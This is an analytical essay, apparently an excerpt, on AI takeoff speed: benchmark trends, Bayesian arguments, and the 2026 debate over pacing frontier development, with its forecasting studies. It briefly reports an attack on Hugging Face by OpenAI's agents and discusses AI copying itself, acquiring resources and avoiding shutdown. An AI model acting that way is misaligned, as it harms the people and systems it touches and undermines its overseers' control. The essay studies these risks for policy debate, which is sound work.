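A smooth average can hide large jumps. If AI at first fails ten tests completely, then each month goes from zero to full marks on one more of them, its average score rises by exactly ten percentage points a month. Someone who cared about only one of the tests would see no progress until the month its score jumped to full marks.

Something like this happened in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions and that people can solve. The test is published by the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet, who argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible. When the foundation released the test in March, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in late July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. All three scores were measured with the foundation's standard software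 for connecting a model to the games. With software that included OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day.

The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months may have been steady if each score is treated as odds of success. The odds were 1 to 199 at 0.5%, about 1 to 2.3 at 30%, and about 1.7 to 1 at 62.7%. They multiplied by about 86 in the first four months and by almost four in the next six weeks, roughly tripling every month in both periods. Three scores can't establish a trend, and these aren't true odds because the test also rewards solving a game in few moves. But percentages do exaggerate how abruptly a system goes from failing nearly everything to passing most of it.

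Neither description settles which one matters for safety. If ARC-AGI-3 had tested the ability to hack power stations, their defenders would have cared about the percentage, since an attacker who succeeds once in 200 attempts is a very different problem from one who succeeds more often than not. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the attacks of 11 September 2001. There had been no attack a tenth as large a year earlier, with headlines a tenth of the size. The causes may have developed continuously, but the public saw a sudden event.

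A gradualist can answer that defenders could have noticed the odds tripling while success was still unlikely. This is true if somebody was testing for that ability and had time to act on the result. If the odds triple every month, they go from one success in 1,000 attempts to an even chance in a little over six months, so defenders would get some warning, but not much.

### How close the developers are

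Sacks's best evidence was about competition. Epoch found that GPT-4 led its index for about a year, while later leaders have held first place for a median of about seven weeks. In early September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on another combined index, published by the firm Artificial Analysis. Three weeks later, Claude Opus 5.5 scored five points higher.

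A short time in first place in these rankings doesn't always mean that a rival has caught up, because a model can lose the position to its own developer's next release. The rankings also cover only models that outsiders can test. By late 2026 companies were holding back some of their strongest systems, and GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public. A company could therefore have a large private lead that doesn't appear in the rankings.

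Even if the developers are close, both views expect that before an acceleration. In the earlier example of accelerating progress, capability first doubles in a year and each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last. If a rival follows the same path seven weeks behind, the leader is about 1.1 times as capable as the rival after one year, about 1.5 times after four years, and about five times after 4.8 years, although the lag stays at seven weeks. Clustering in the early years is therefore weak evidence against a decisive lead later.

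It is better evidence against Yudkowsky's original picture of one hidden project that far outpaces the world. It also fits Hanson's forecast, which predicted a small gap between developers and fast growth for all of them. Many companies now seem to expect such growth. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer of Meta, which is not usually considered the leader, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that forthcoming models could automate AI research, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

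Some optimists no longer argue that takeoff will be slow and rely only on competition. In a November 2026 debate, *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira questioned one of them, Prakash Narayanan, an AI commentator who once described himself as e/acc (not the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan). Narayanan expects recursive self-improvement within a year and thinks AI may already be smarter than any individual person. He still puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", because he sees AI as a "multiplayer game" in which somebody has to pay for every data centre, so no single AI can take control of the future. He also thinks self-improvement is less powerful than its advocates believe.

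This position is more robust than Sacks's because faster progress doesn't refute it. But competition protects people only if some of the competitors are on their side. Christiano worries about many AI systems failing together, and Kulveit about companies replacing people one by one. Both scenarios occur in a market full of rivals.

### What smooth progress proves

Under Bayes's rule, a person should update their odds between two views by multiplying them by how much more probable the evidence is on one view than on the other. Suppose someone initially considers gradual and sudden takeoff equally likely, and thinks smooth progress up to now had a probability of 0.9 on the gradual view. If its probability was 0.7 on the sudden view, their belief in a gradual takeoff should rise from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%. If its probability was only 0.2 on the sudden view, their belief should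 rise to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%.

| Belief in a gradual takeoff before | After, if the sudden view gave smooth progress 0.7 | After, if it gave 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 33% |
| 50% | 56% | 82% |
| 90% | 92% | 98% |

Even if rapid takeoff is coming, there was some probability of seeing the evidence we have seen since 2022. If that probability was 0.7, nobody should change their mind much. If it was about 0.2, the evidence is strong enough to persuade most undecided people, though not a committed pessimist. Sacks's post makes sense only if the probability was about 0.2 or lower. Yudkowsky's defenders would put it at 0.7 or higher, since they think the jump comes at the end and almost anything can happen before it. The two sides can therefore agree on every benchmark score since 2022 and still disagree about whether the forecast failed.

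Some gradualists who work on AI safety have used AI's income to estimate how likely a gradual takeoff is. They define the sudden view as the claim that general AI systems will earn relatively little before growth explodes, between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, and they give each factor of ten in that range equal probability. Reaching $100 billion takes four of the six factors of ten, so under the sudden view AI had only a one-in-three chance of earning that much before growth exploded. If the gradual view made it almost certain, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should be about 75% confident in a gradual takeoff once AI earns that much. AI has probably reached that level. In August 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic's annual revenue rate had passed $65 billion, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion.

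A defender of the sudden view rejected the method, arguing that a belief that some future kind of AI will take off quickly doesn't predict how much money present chatbots earn. The defender compared this belief to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be absurd, on this argument, to assign the law a range of half-lives and then mark it down for the result. The defender added that everyone expected annual revenue of at least $1 billion, because translation alone is supposedly a $60 billion industry.

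Gradualists argued that if ordinary AI transforms the world before dangerous AI arrives, the takeoff has been gradual, whatever the systems are called. Anyone who predicts a sudden takeoff must therefore also predict that ordinary AI won't earn enough to transform the world first, and each tenfold increase in its revenue makes that less likely. The argument is good, but it applies mostly to revenue levels still to come, because $100 billion a year is only a thousandth of world output.

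Gradualists admitted that quiet years will always seem to favour their view. Suppose Alice thinks a dam will burst at midnight and Bob thinks it could burst at any moment before then. Every quiet hour makes Bob's view less likely, and nothing can count in his favour until the dam bursts. It is legitimate to treat quiet years as evidence for the gradual view in the same way, but that view also predicts a takeoff, just as Alice expects the dam to burst.

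I think 0.7 is too generous to the sudden view as people held it in 2008. Yudkowsky expected AI to move quickly from the apparent level of a village idiot to that of an Einstein, and he now says he was wrong about how long this would take. Someone who held his old view should have found the years since GPT-4 rather unlikely. The newer view, that AI could improve steadily until it automates research and then accelerate sharply, predicted those years well. Evidence against the old view therefore counts little against the newer one.

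Christiano's test is a problem for the gradualists too, because world output shows no sign yet of the rapid growth he expected before the most powerful AI arrived. If AI takes over its own research in the next year or two, as Prakash Narayanan expects, the economy may not have time to change first. By Christiano's definition that would be a fast takeoff, even though scores had risen smoothly until then.

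No evidence could raise Prakash Narayanan's estimate of zero, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Shapira asked whether anything could change his mind, such as an incident far more shocking than the attack on Hugging Face. Prakash Narayanan answered that he expected far crazier things than that, perhaps including the death of all biological creatures, but that he ruled out the death of all humans.

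### Scoring Hanson and Yudkowsky

Some forecasts from the original debate can already be checked. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judged them by who would have been more surprised by later events, someone who had believed Hanson or someone who had believed Yudkowsky.

| Question | Hanson in 2008–2011 | Yudkowsky in 2008–2011 | Reviewer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a database of facts that people enter by hand | Promising | Almost hopeless | Yudkowsky |
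| Which comes first, AI or digital copies of brains | Copies slightly likelier | AI | Yudkowsky, narrowly |
| Whether AIs can share what they learn | Easily, once designs standardise | With great difficulty | Hanson |
| Whether improving one AI helps others | Yes | Mostly no | Hanson |
| Whether algorithms matter more than computing power | Doubtful | Yes | Hanson |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, though the result could range from a tie to a clear win for him depending on how a reader weighs the questions. The question about computing power is the most relevant to takeoff speed. Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as clever as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, perhaps even one from 1996. If so, one team in a basement could make a sudden leap in secret. Instead, developers got their breakthroughs by training on ever larger numbers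 of chips, which takes time and money and is hard to hide. The compute overhang makes this protection against a secret leap weaker now than in 2008.

The reviewer left some questions open. Yudkowsky thought a good enough design could do without most accumulated human knowledge, and AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his view. Language models, which train on a large share of everything people have written, were evidence for Hanson's. Developers have since added a good deal of trial-and-error training, which shifts the evidence slightly back towards Yudkowsky. He also claims to have predicted that simple designs would prove good at many things, but the reviewer searched the debate and found no clear statement of this.

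Readers of the review disagreed about the scoring. One would have given the question about shared learning to Yudkowsky, because two language models can't exchange their internal representations and developers mostly retrain models from scratch. Another thought that short timelines and general-purpose designs favoured Yudkowsky, while the importance of computing power and large investment favoured Hanson. That reader thought it was too early to judge most of the other questions. The forecasts that can be judged so far are mainly about how people would build AI, and none of them tests what happens when AI improves itself.

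### How *AI 2027* is doing

*AI 2027* is easier to check because it gives dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors described month by month how AI might automate its own development. In early 2026 they graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the other predictions were roughly on time.

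Their scenario had AI able to outperform the best human programmers by March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 35 months, until about March 2028. Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved earlier, towards a similar date. The AI Futures Project, his research group, reported in spring 2026 that his median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. He is forecasting the arrival of an "automated coder", when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. METR's revised time horizons and results from new models were among the reasons for the change.

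The scenario has been more accurate about how much AI speeds up research. In it, AI doubles the leading company's pace of algorithmic progress by late 2026 and triples it in January 2027. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic covers overall progress, not just algorithms, but the scenario's forecast was at least close.

Sacks's post can't yet be tested against the rest of the scenario, in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence in about nine months. Kokotajlo currently forecasts that those months won't begin until the middle of 2028.

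## The 2026 calls to pace AI development and the accelerationist replies

In the summer of 2026, the people running the AI companies began to forecast an acceleration themselves. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that leading developers thought machines were starting to speed up their own evolution. Many of them also asked for ways to slow AI development, and gave its speed as a reason. Their opponents replied within days, mostly without arguing about speed.

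### An option to slow down

In late July about 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading developers signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody could say how much this would speed up progress, but the signatories feared that it might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

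The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* praises this choice because it let people sign even if they doubted that it was time to slow down, and complains that many opponents ignored it. Someone who gives a sudden acceleration only a one-in-ten chance could reasonably sign, since governments might need years to agree on inspections and could not start once the acceleration was under way. Verdon's reply to Leahy, that it was "far too early", is a weaker objection to preparation than to restrictions. But people who fear central power can still object to preparation, because an authority able to slow AI might abuse that ability.

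Some signers went further. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who described a race towards an intelligence explosion, wrote that "Going slower would give us much-needed time to make it go well", and added that nobody was willing to stop alone. Anthropic had already said that the world should be able to slow development temporarily if recursive self-improvement greatly accelerated progress.

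Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, which Hotz and Yudkowsky had argued over. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind the others.

### Amodei's extra year or two

On 12 September Dario Amodei called on developers to slow the rate at which they improve AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons, the first being that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. "Left unchecked, it could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems", he wrote. Eight weeks later METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which gave him some support.

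His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This reason also depends on speed, because a fault in weak agents matters more if strong agents are only months away.

Amodei proposed three steps:

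1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

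The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly", so he wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime.

He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. How much developers would have to slow down to gain that time depends on how far away those levels are. If AI would reach them in T years at the present pace, slowing to a fraction f of that pace would add T × (1/f − 1) years.

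| Time left at the present pace | Pace needed to gain one year | Pace needed to gain two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 33% of the present pace | 20% |
| 1 year | 50% | 33% |
| 2 years | 67% | 50% |

If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, halving it would only restore the pace of 2024 and 2025. That would gain a year if the critical level is a year away, but only six months if it is six months away, as in Amodei's more worrying forecast. The people who most fear a sudden takeoff therefore need the harshest slowdown to gain the same amount of time.

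Amodei had not wanted this earlier because he thought the models available when a pause was proposed in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Leahy had asked Verdon when the right time for action would be and how anyone would know. For Amodei, that time came when AI was strong enough to study and had begun to speed up its own development.

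### A minimum wait between generations

On 30 November Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "everything is happening faster" and set out five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) lists them as compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a waiting period, and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. The waiting period would limit the pace of development by barring developers, for about 60 to 90 days, from using a much stronger new model to improve the next generation. A government agency could extend the wait.

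This would set a minimum length for each round of self-improvement. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow about six rounds a year, and a 90-day wait about four. If each new model were twice as capable as the last, capability could grow by at most 64 times a year under the shorter wait and 16 times under the longer one. Anthropic is already trying a voluntary 14-day wait, which under the same assumptions would allow 26 rounds a year and growth of about 67 million times. A two-week wait gives researchers some time to examine a new model but does almost nothing to limit an intelligence explosion.

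According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compared the wait to a control rod in a reactor. The delayed neutrons that slowed the reaction in Fermi's first pile are a closer analogy.

The proposal limits how often a new generation can contribute, but not how much better each one can be. A developer might also make many small improvements, each too minor to trigger the wait, and could keep using the previous model for research during the wait. If engineers need six months to understand and correct a serious fault, 90 days is too short unless the agency extends it. The wait would still prevent the fastest takeoffs, in which successive generations arrive within days or weeks, if every leading developer obeyed it.

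Anthropic itself postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Small-scale research continues. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the safeguards were not ready.

Mowshowitz, who wants much stronger limits, doubted that the first step was working as promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he wrote that the companies had let evaluators in without giving them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. If he is right, outsiders could not be sure that a developer was observing the waiting period.

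### The replies, sorted by their grounds

Amodei quickly won support from his rivals. *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express reports that Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was right. Opponents gave several reasons for disagreeing.

| Ground for the objection | Who raised it | Effect of a faster takeoff on the argument |
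|---|---|---|
| AI is less advanced than the companies claim | Michael Burry, an investor who predicted the 2008 housing crash | Weakens it |
| China would overtake the United States | President Trump | Strengthens it |
| A few companies or officials would gain too much power | Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, and Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil | Could strengthen or weaken it |
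| The companies are serving their own interests | Burry and David Sacks | Little |

Burry came closest to disputing the forecast. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that he questioned whether present systems count as AGI and thought talk of danger was useful hype before the companies went public. But his doubt was about how advanced AI was, and a system can fall short of AGI while improving very quickly. Ramez Naam made the more careful argument against an acceleration that month.

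Burry, Trump, Gomez, Le Pogam and Sacks each objected to the remedy or to the people proposing it. None of them objected on the grounds that a sudden takeoff would be good. Nick Land, by contrast, embraces runaway change, and Prakash Narayanan doesn't fear it.

### China and the size of the lead

Trump refused to slow down substantially because he thought the United States had to keep its lead over China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Aschenbrenner had reached a similar conclusion from a forecast of explosive progress, because a short lead matters more when AI improves quickly. With a nine-month lead, a country's best system is about 1.7 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every year, and almost five times as capable if it doubles every four months. The forecast that makes Amodei want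 to slow down therefore also implies that a country would lose more by slowing down alone.

Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker. An American slowdown that gained one or two extra years would erase that lead if China kept its pace. Amodei relies on limits to China's supply of advanced chips, protection against theft and, eventually, an international agreement. He also objects to companies in China training their models on the outputs of American ones.

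Mowshowitz thinks the United States has more room than this, because catching up with the leader is easier than pushing the frontier forward. If Chinese developers depend partly on copying American models, they will slow down when the Americans do. The argument is plausible, but it weakens as Chinese developers get closer to the frontier and have more to contribute themselves.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times also rejected Amodei's proposal. Trump thought a slowdown would give away America's lead, whereas Global Times, according to Alberto, described the plan as a way to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. If both countries observed a speed limit, the gap between them would stay roughly the same, so the country behind has a reason to refuse one even if it also fears a sudden takeoff.

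### A cartel, or a kill switch

Gomez objected that a few dominant Silicon Valley companies were asking to bend competition rules and set terms for everyone else, which he called "a cartel by any other name". His charge has some basis, because Amodei wanted government help with competition law, which exists to prevent the kind of agreement in which rivals hold back together. Altman replied that developers need not wait for an exemption to improve their safety work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported deliberate pacing but shared the worry that a handful of companies would control AI.

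Le Pogam directed his objection at the government. He wrote that Amodei had spent pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off, and he called the plan "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. He also expected the largest companies to write rules that only they could afford to follow. Andreessen had made the same argument with his story of the Baptists and the bootleggers, and Verdon had given a similar warning about an AI cartel.

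But a waiting period is an odd rule for an established company to choose if it wants to keep others out. It restricts the leader most, since the leader cannot use its newest model while competitors catch up. A start-up like Argil would not face the rule until it was building some of the strongest models in the world. Le Pogam has a stronger point about officials, since Amodei wants authorities to be able to stop a company from training or using a model. Clear procedures and the courts could limit abuse of that power but cannot rule it out.

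Someone with these fears could support or oppose a speed limit, depending on how quickly AI improves. In a gradual takeoff, competitors can keep one another in check, and a powerful regulator may do more harm than good. In a sudden takeoff, a single developer could end up with more power than any regulator, so an accelerationist who hates concentrated power might prefer the speed limit. Neither Gomez nor Le Pogam addressed a sudden takeoff in the objections reported here.

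### "You guys are the frontier"

Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that if their unreleased models were really dangerous, they could stop building them. "You guys are the frontier," he wrote. He accused them of demanding their preferred regulation as a condition of holding back, which he thought would look like blackmail. In August 2025 he had argued that the forecast of a rapid takeoff had proved wrong, but his answer to Amodei would be the same whether the companies were right or wrong about speed.

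The usual reply is that a developer who stops alone only gives a competitor the lead. Sacks was still partly right, since OpenAI had already paused some training by then, and two months later Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are often only a few months apart. It would use up half of a three-month lead. Companies can therefore make some time for safety on their own, but far less than the extra year or two that Amodei wanted.

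Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but shares the accelerationists' distrust of the companies. He thinks Amodei should not design the regulation, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. A few days before the essay appeared, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had said that developers stressed security problems because they planned to sell security products.

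These suspicions are reasonable, but they don't show that the forecast is wrong, because a company can profit from saying something true. They are a reason to want outside evidence. METR supplied some in November, though with heavy redactions.

### Who changed their policy, and why

Amodei is the strongest example of someone whose policy followed a change in his view of speed. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, and he gave the acceleration as the first of two things that changed his mind. He defines pacing as keeping progress slow enough for safety work to keep up, so he would have no reason to call for pacing if progress slowed to that rate by itself. The Hugging Face attack and the greater value of studying present models also influenced him, so it is impossible to tell whether the acceleration alone would have been enough.

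He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes that developers can build AI safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but speed alone would not make him stop altogether. He rejects the comparison of AI to a throw of dice with fixed odds, which Leahy had used against Verdon, because he thinks careful developers can improve the odds. Mowshowitz asked him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country joined, since his answer would show how much of his objection depends on China.

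Altman's motives are harder to separate. Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* cites a Bloomberg News report from the day before the essay was published. It said Altman had told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down but worried that its competitors would not cooperate. He later explained, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'". He expected progress to remain rapid, though slower than it could be, because safety checks are expensive. OpenAI's accidents that summer explain this policy at least as well as a new forecast does.

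Christiano, who had long expected a gradual takeoff, warned in September of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He joined the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit to reduce the risk. The warning was about timelines rather than takeoff speed. His November call for a pause is better evidence of his view of takeoff speed, because it came with a forecast of very rapid progress, but it only made a policy he already favoured more urgent.

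Other supporters changed less. Musk had already signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's direction and one of his colleagues had reported early signs of recursive self-improvement. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing advanced models, arguing that they had promised only to moderate the pace. Anthropic released two in November before suspending new frontier releases.

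Some accelerationists may come to accept pacing while still aiming for rapid AI progress. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) summarized his case as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". One argument for that view is that a serious accident could lead to a public backlash and a ban, which would delay AI more than some months of caution. This argument assumes that accidents could be bad enough to alarm voters, but it doesn't depend on a sudden takeoff.

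Some politicians want to go further than Amodei. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Like Yudkowsky in his debate with Hotz, they object to how far AI would surpass people, however long that takes. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, the same month Anthropic will decide whether its safeguards are good enough to begin training its next model.

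## How often the disagreement was about speed: the cases compared

Most of Amodei's opponents attacked his remedy or his motives rather than his forecast. Both sides had often argued about AI policy this way, even when someone had raised the question of speed. The table compares thirteen debates, texts and policies. "Partly" means that the forecast was one reason among several, or that the policy depended on the forecast although nobody used it as an argument.

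| Case | What people said about speed | Did a policy follow from it? | Who treated it as a crux? | What else divided people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 | Growth shared by many developers, or foom in one project | Yes, for both | Nearly both | Whether one project could outrun the rest |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021 | Probably gradual, or probably sudden | Partly | Neither | How hard alignment is |
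| Andreessen's essays, 2023 | Very fast progress, with no dates | No | Nobody | Whether AI can have goals, and who gains from rules |
| Hotz and Leahy, 2023 | Steady progress, or a possible threshold | Yes, for Hotz | Hotz | Alignment, and who should hold power |
| Hotz and Yudkowsky, 2023 | No foom, or fast progress with or without foom | Yes, for Hotz | Hotz | How hard alignment is, and whether AIs would cooperate |
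| Verdon and Fridman, 2023 | Verdon doubted a fast takeoff | Partly | Nobody asked | Concentrated power |
| Verdon and Leahy, 2024 | Neither gave a forecast | Partly ("far too early") | Nobody asked | Values, institutions, central power |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A decade of progress in a year or less | Yes, to hurry | Aschenbrenner | State control or open source |
| OpenAI and MIRI, 2025 | Continuous progress, which MIRI called undefined | Yes, for OpenAI | OpenAI | Whether lessons carry over to stronger systems |
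| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Decades to change the economy | Partly | Nobody | Whether people can control AI without aligning it |
| Sacks, 2025–26 | The rapid-takeoff forecast had failed | Partly | Nobody | Companies' motives, and their ties to the state |
| Amodei and his critics, 2026 | Progress was already accelerating | Yes, for Amodei | Amodei | China, cartels, companies' motives |
| Shapira and Prakash Narayanan, 2026 | AI might improve itself within a year | No | Neither | Whether rivalry among AIs protects people |

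In six cases a policy clearly followed from somebody's forecast, and in another five it partly did. But only Hanson and Yudkowsky came close to sharing a crux. In five cases one party treated speed as a crux, and in the other seven nobody clearly did.

Only one of the thirteen cases, Hotz against Yudkowsky, was between an accelerationist who expected gradual progress and a pessimist who expected something like a sudden jump. Even there, Yudkowsky said the outcome didn't depend on the jump. Several people in the other cases held forecasts that, under the claim, belong to the opposing side. Leahy and Christiano feared AI although they thought a sudden takeoff was the less likely kind, and Aschenbrenner expected an intelligence explosion and wanted America to hurry.

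These numbers are weak evidence of how often speed matters in AI policy generally. All thirteen cases come from a search for arguments about speed, so they probably exaggerate how often speed comes up. The counts may also miss some cruxes, because hardly anyone asked a speaker what they would want if the other side's forecast were right.

The cases also overlap, with Yudkowsky taking part in three and Hotz, Leahy and Verdon in two each. Some of the "partly" answers were difficult judgments too. Policy followed from speed in eleven cases if every "partly" is counted as a yes, and in six if none are.

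### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more systematic test in April and May 2023. It brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and asked them to work out why. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events). The other eleven were researchers concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

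The participants argued on a private forum and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other person's view before looking for cruxes. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the end, each side could describe the other's best arguments fairly accurately.

The two groups still disagreed. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported each group's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously after GPT-4's release.

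The researchers and participants thought of about 250 possible cruxes and made quick forecasts on the best 33. Nearly all of these would resolve by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view of the risk. From these answers, the researchers calculated how much disagreement should remain, on average, once everybody knew the outcomes.

The question that would most reduce the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. In the example pair, the sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%. If such a group found these abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 percentage points, because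 the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. If not, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. The second result seemed likelier, so on average the gap would shrink by about one point.

Two of the other questions were closely related to takeoff speed. One asked whether an AI would, without being told to, write and release software that was better at writing AI software. The other asked whether the computing power needed to match the best results in a major field of AI would fall a hundredfold within one month, a scenario similar to the hidden algorithm that Leahy described to Hotz. Answering either question would close only about 1.5% of the typical gap.

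Participants did think self-improvement was relevant. All eight concerned participants who answered the first question, and nine of the ten sceptics, said that such an event would make them more worried. But the sceptics would not become much more worried. One, whom the researchers called Ash, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.10% and would raise this to 0.12%. A concerned participant called Pascal would go from 9% to 10%. The gap between their estimates would therefore widen slightly if an AI wrote its own successor.

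This is evidence that the camps disagree about more than recursive self-improvement. It is weaker evidence about how takeoff affects policy, because the participants were estimating the risk of catastrophe, not choosing policies. The sceptics also weren't accelerationists. One said that a 1% risk was high, and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

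### Fast growth as good news or bad

The participants also forecast whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. At that rate, output doubles in about five years, a little more slowly than in Christiano's definition of a gradual takeoff. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and everyone in the concerned group gave a higher forecast than any of the sceptics. On this question, at least, the two groups disagreed widely about how quickly AI would change the world.

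The participants disagreed about how fast growth would affect the chance of catastrophe. Six of the eleven concerned participants thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and the other five thought more likely. Among the sceptics, two said less likely, five said more likely, and four said it would make no difference. One participant reasoned that an economy could grow this quickly only if people had found a way to control its AI systems. Others thought AI this useful would soon become dangerous.

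Learning the answer would therefore widen the typical gap by about 5%. A growth forecast is a poor crux if people who agree on it draw opposite conclusions from it. These opposite conclusions also help explain Yudkowsky's objection to Christiano's test. If the economy grows visibly for several years, people have survived long enough to measure the growth.

### 2045 and 2450

Over longer periods, the two groups' forecasts were much more alike. The researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, AI halving the human population, or AI making people's lives very unhappy on average.

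| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The figures are medians, so the first three rows don't have to add up to the last. The sceptics thought disaster was fairly likely, but much later. People who agree about how dangerous AI is but expect disaster at dates centuries apart will probably want different policies now.

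The groups also agreed about when very capable AI would arrive. The concerned group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that by 2100 AI would be better than people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics said it would never happen.

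If the sceptics' forecasts are consistent, they imply an extremely slow takeoff, with at least 350 years between AI that beats people at nearly all mental work and AI that runs the world. Their reasons were similar to those of Narayanan and Kapoor. They thought that the last few per cent of tasks might be the hardest, as with self-driving cars, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might decide not to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic put the chance of this last possibility at about 20%, and the median concerned participant put it at 4%.

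This is the strongest support in the study for the idea that takeoff speed underlies the disagreement. It also helps explain why the short-term cruxes did so badly, because no event before 2030 could settle a disagreement about what happens after 2100. But the date when AI takes charge depends on whether people hand over power and whether AI wants it, as well as on speed, and the sceptics doubted that AI would want it.

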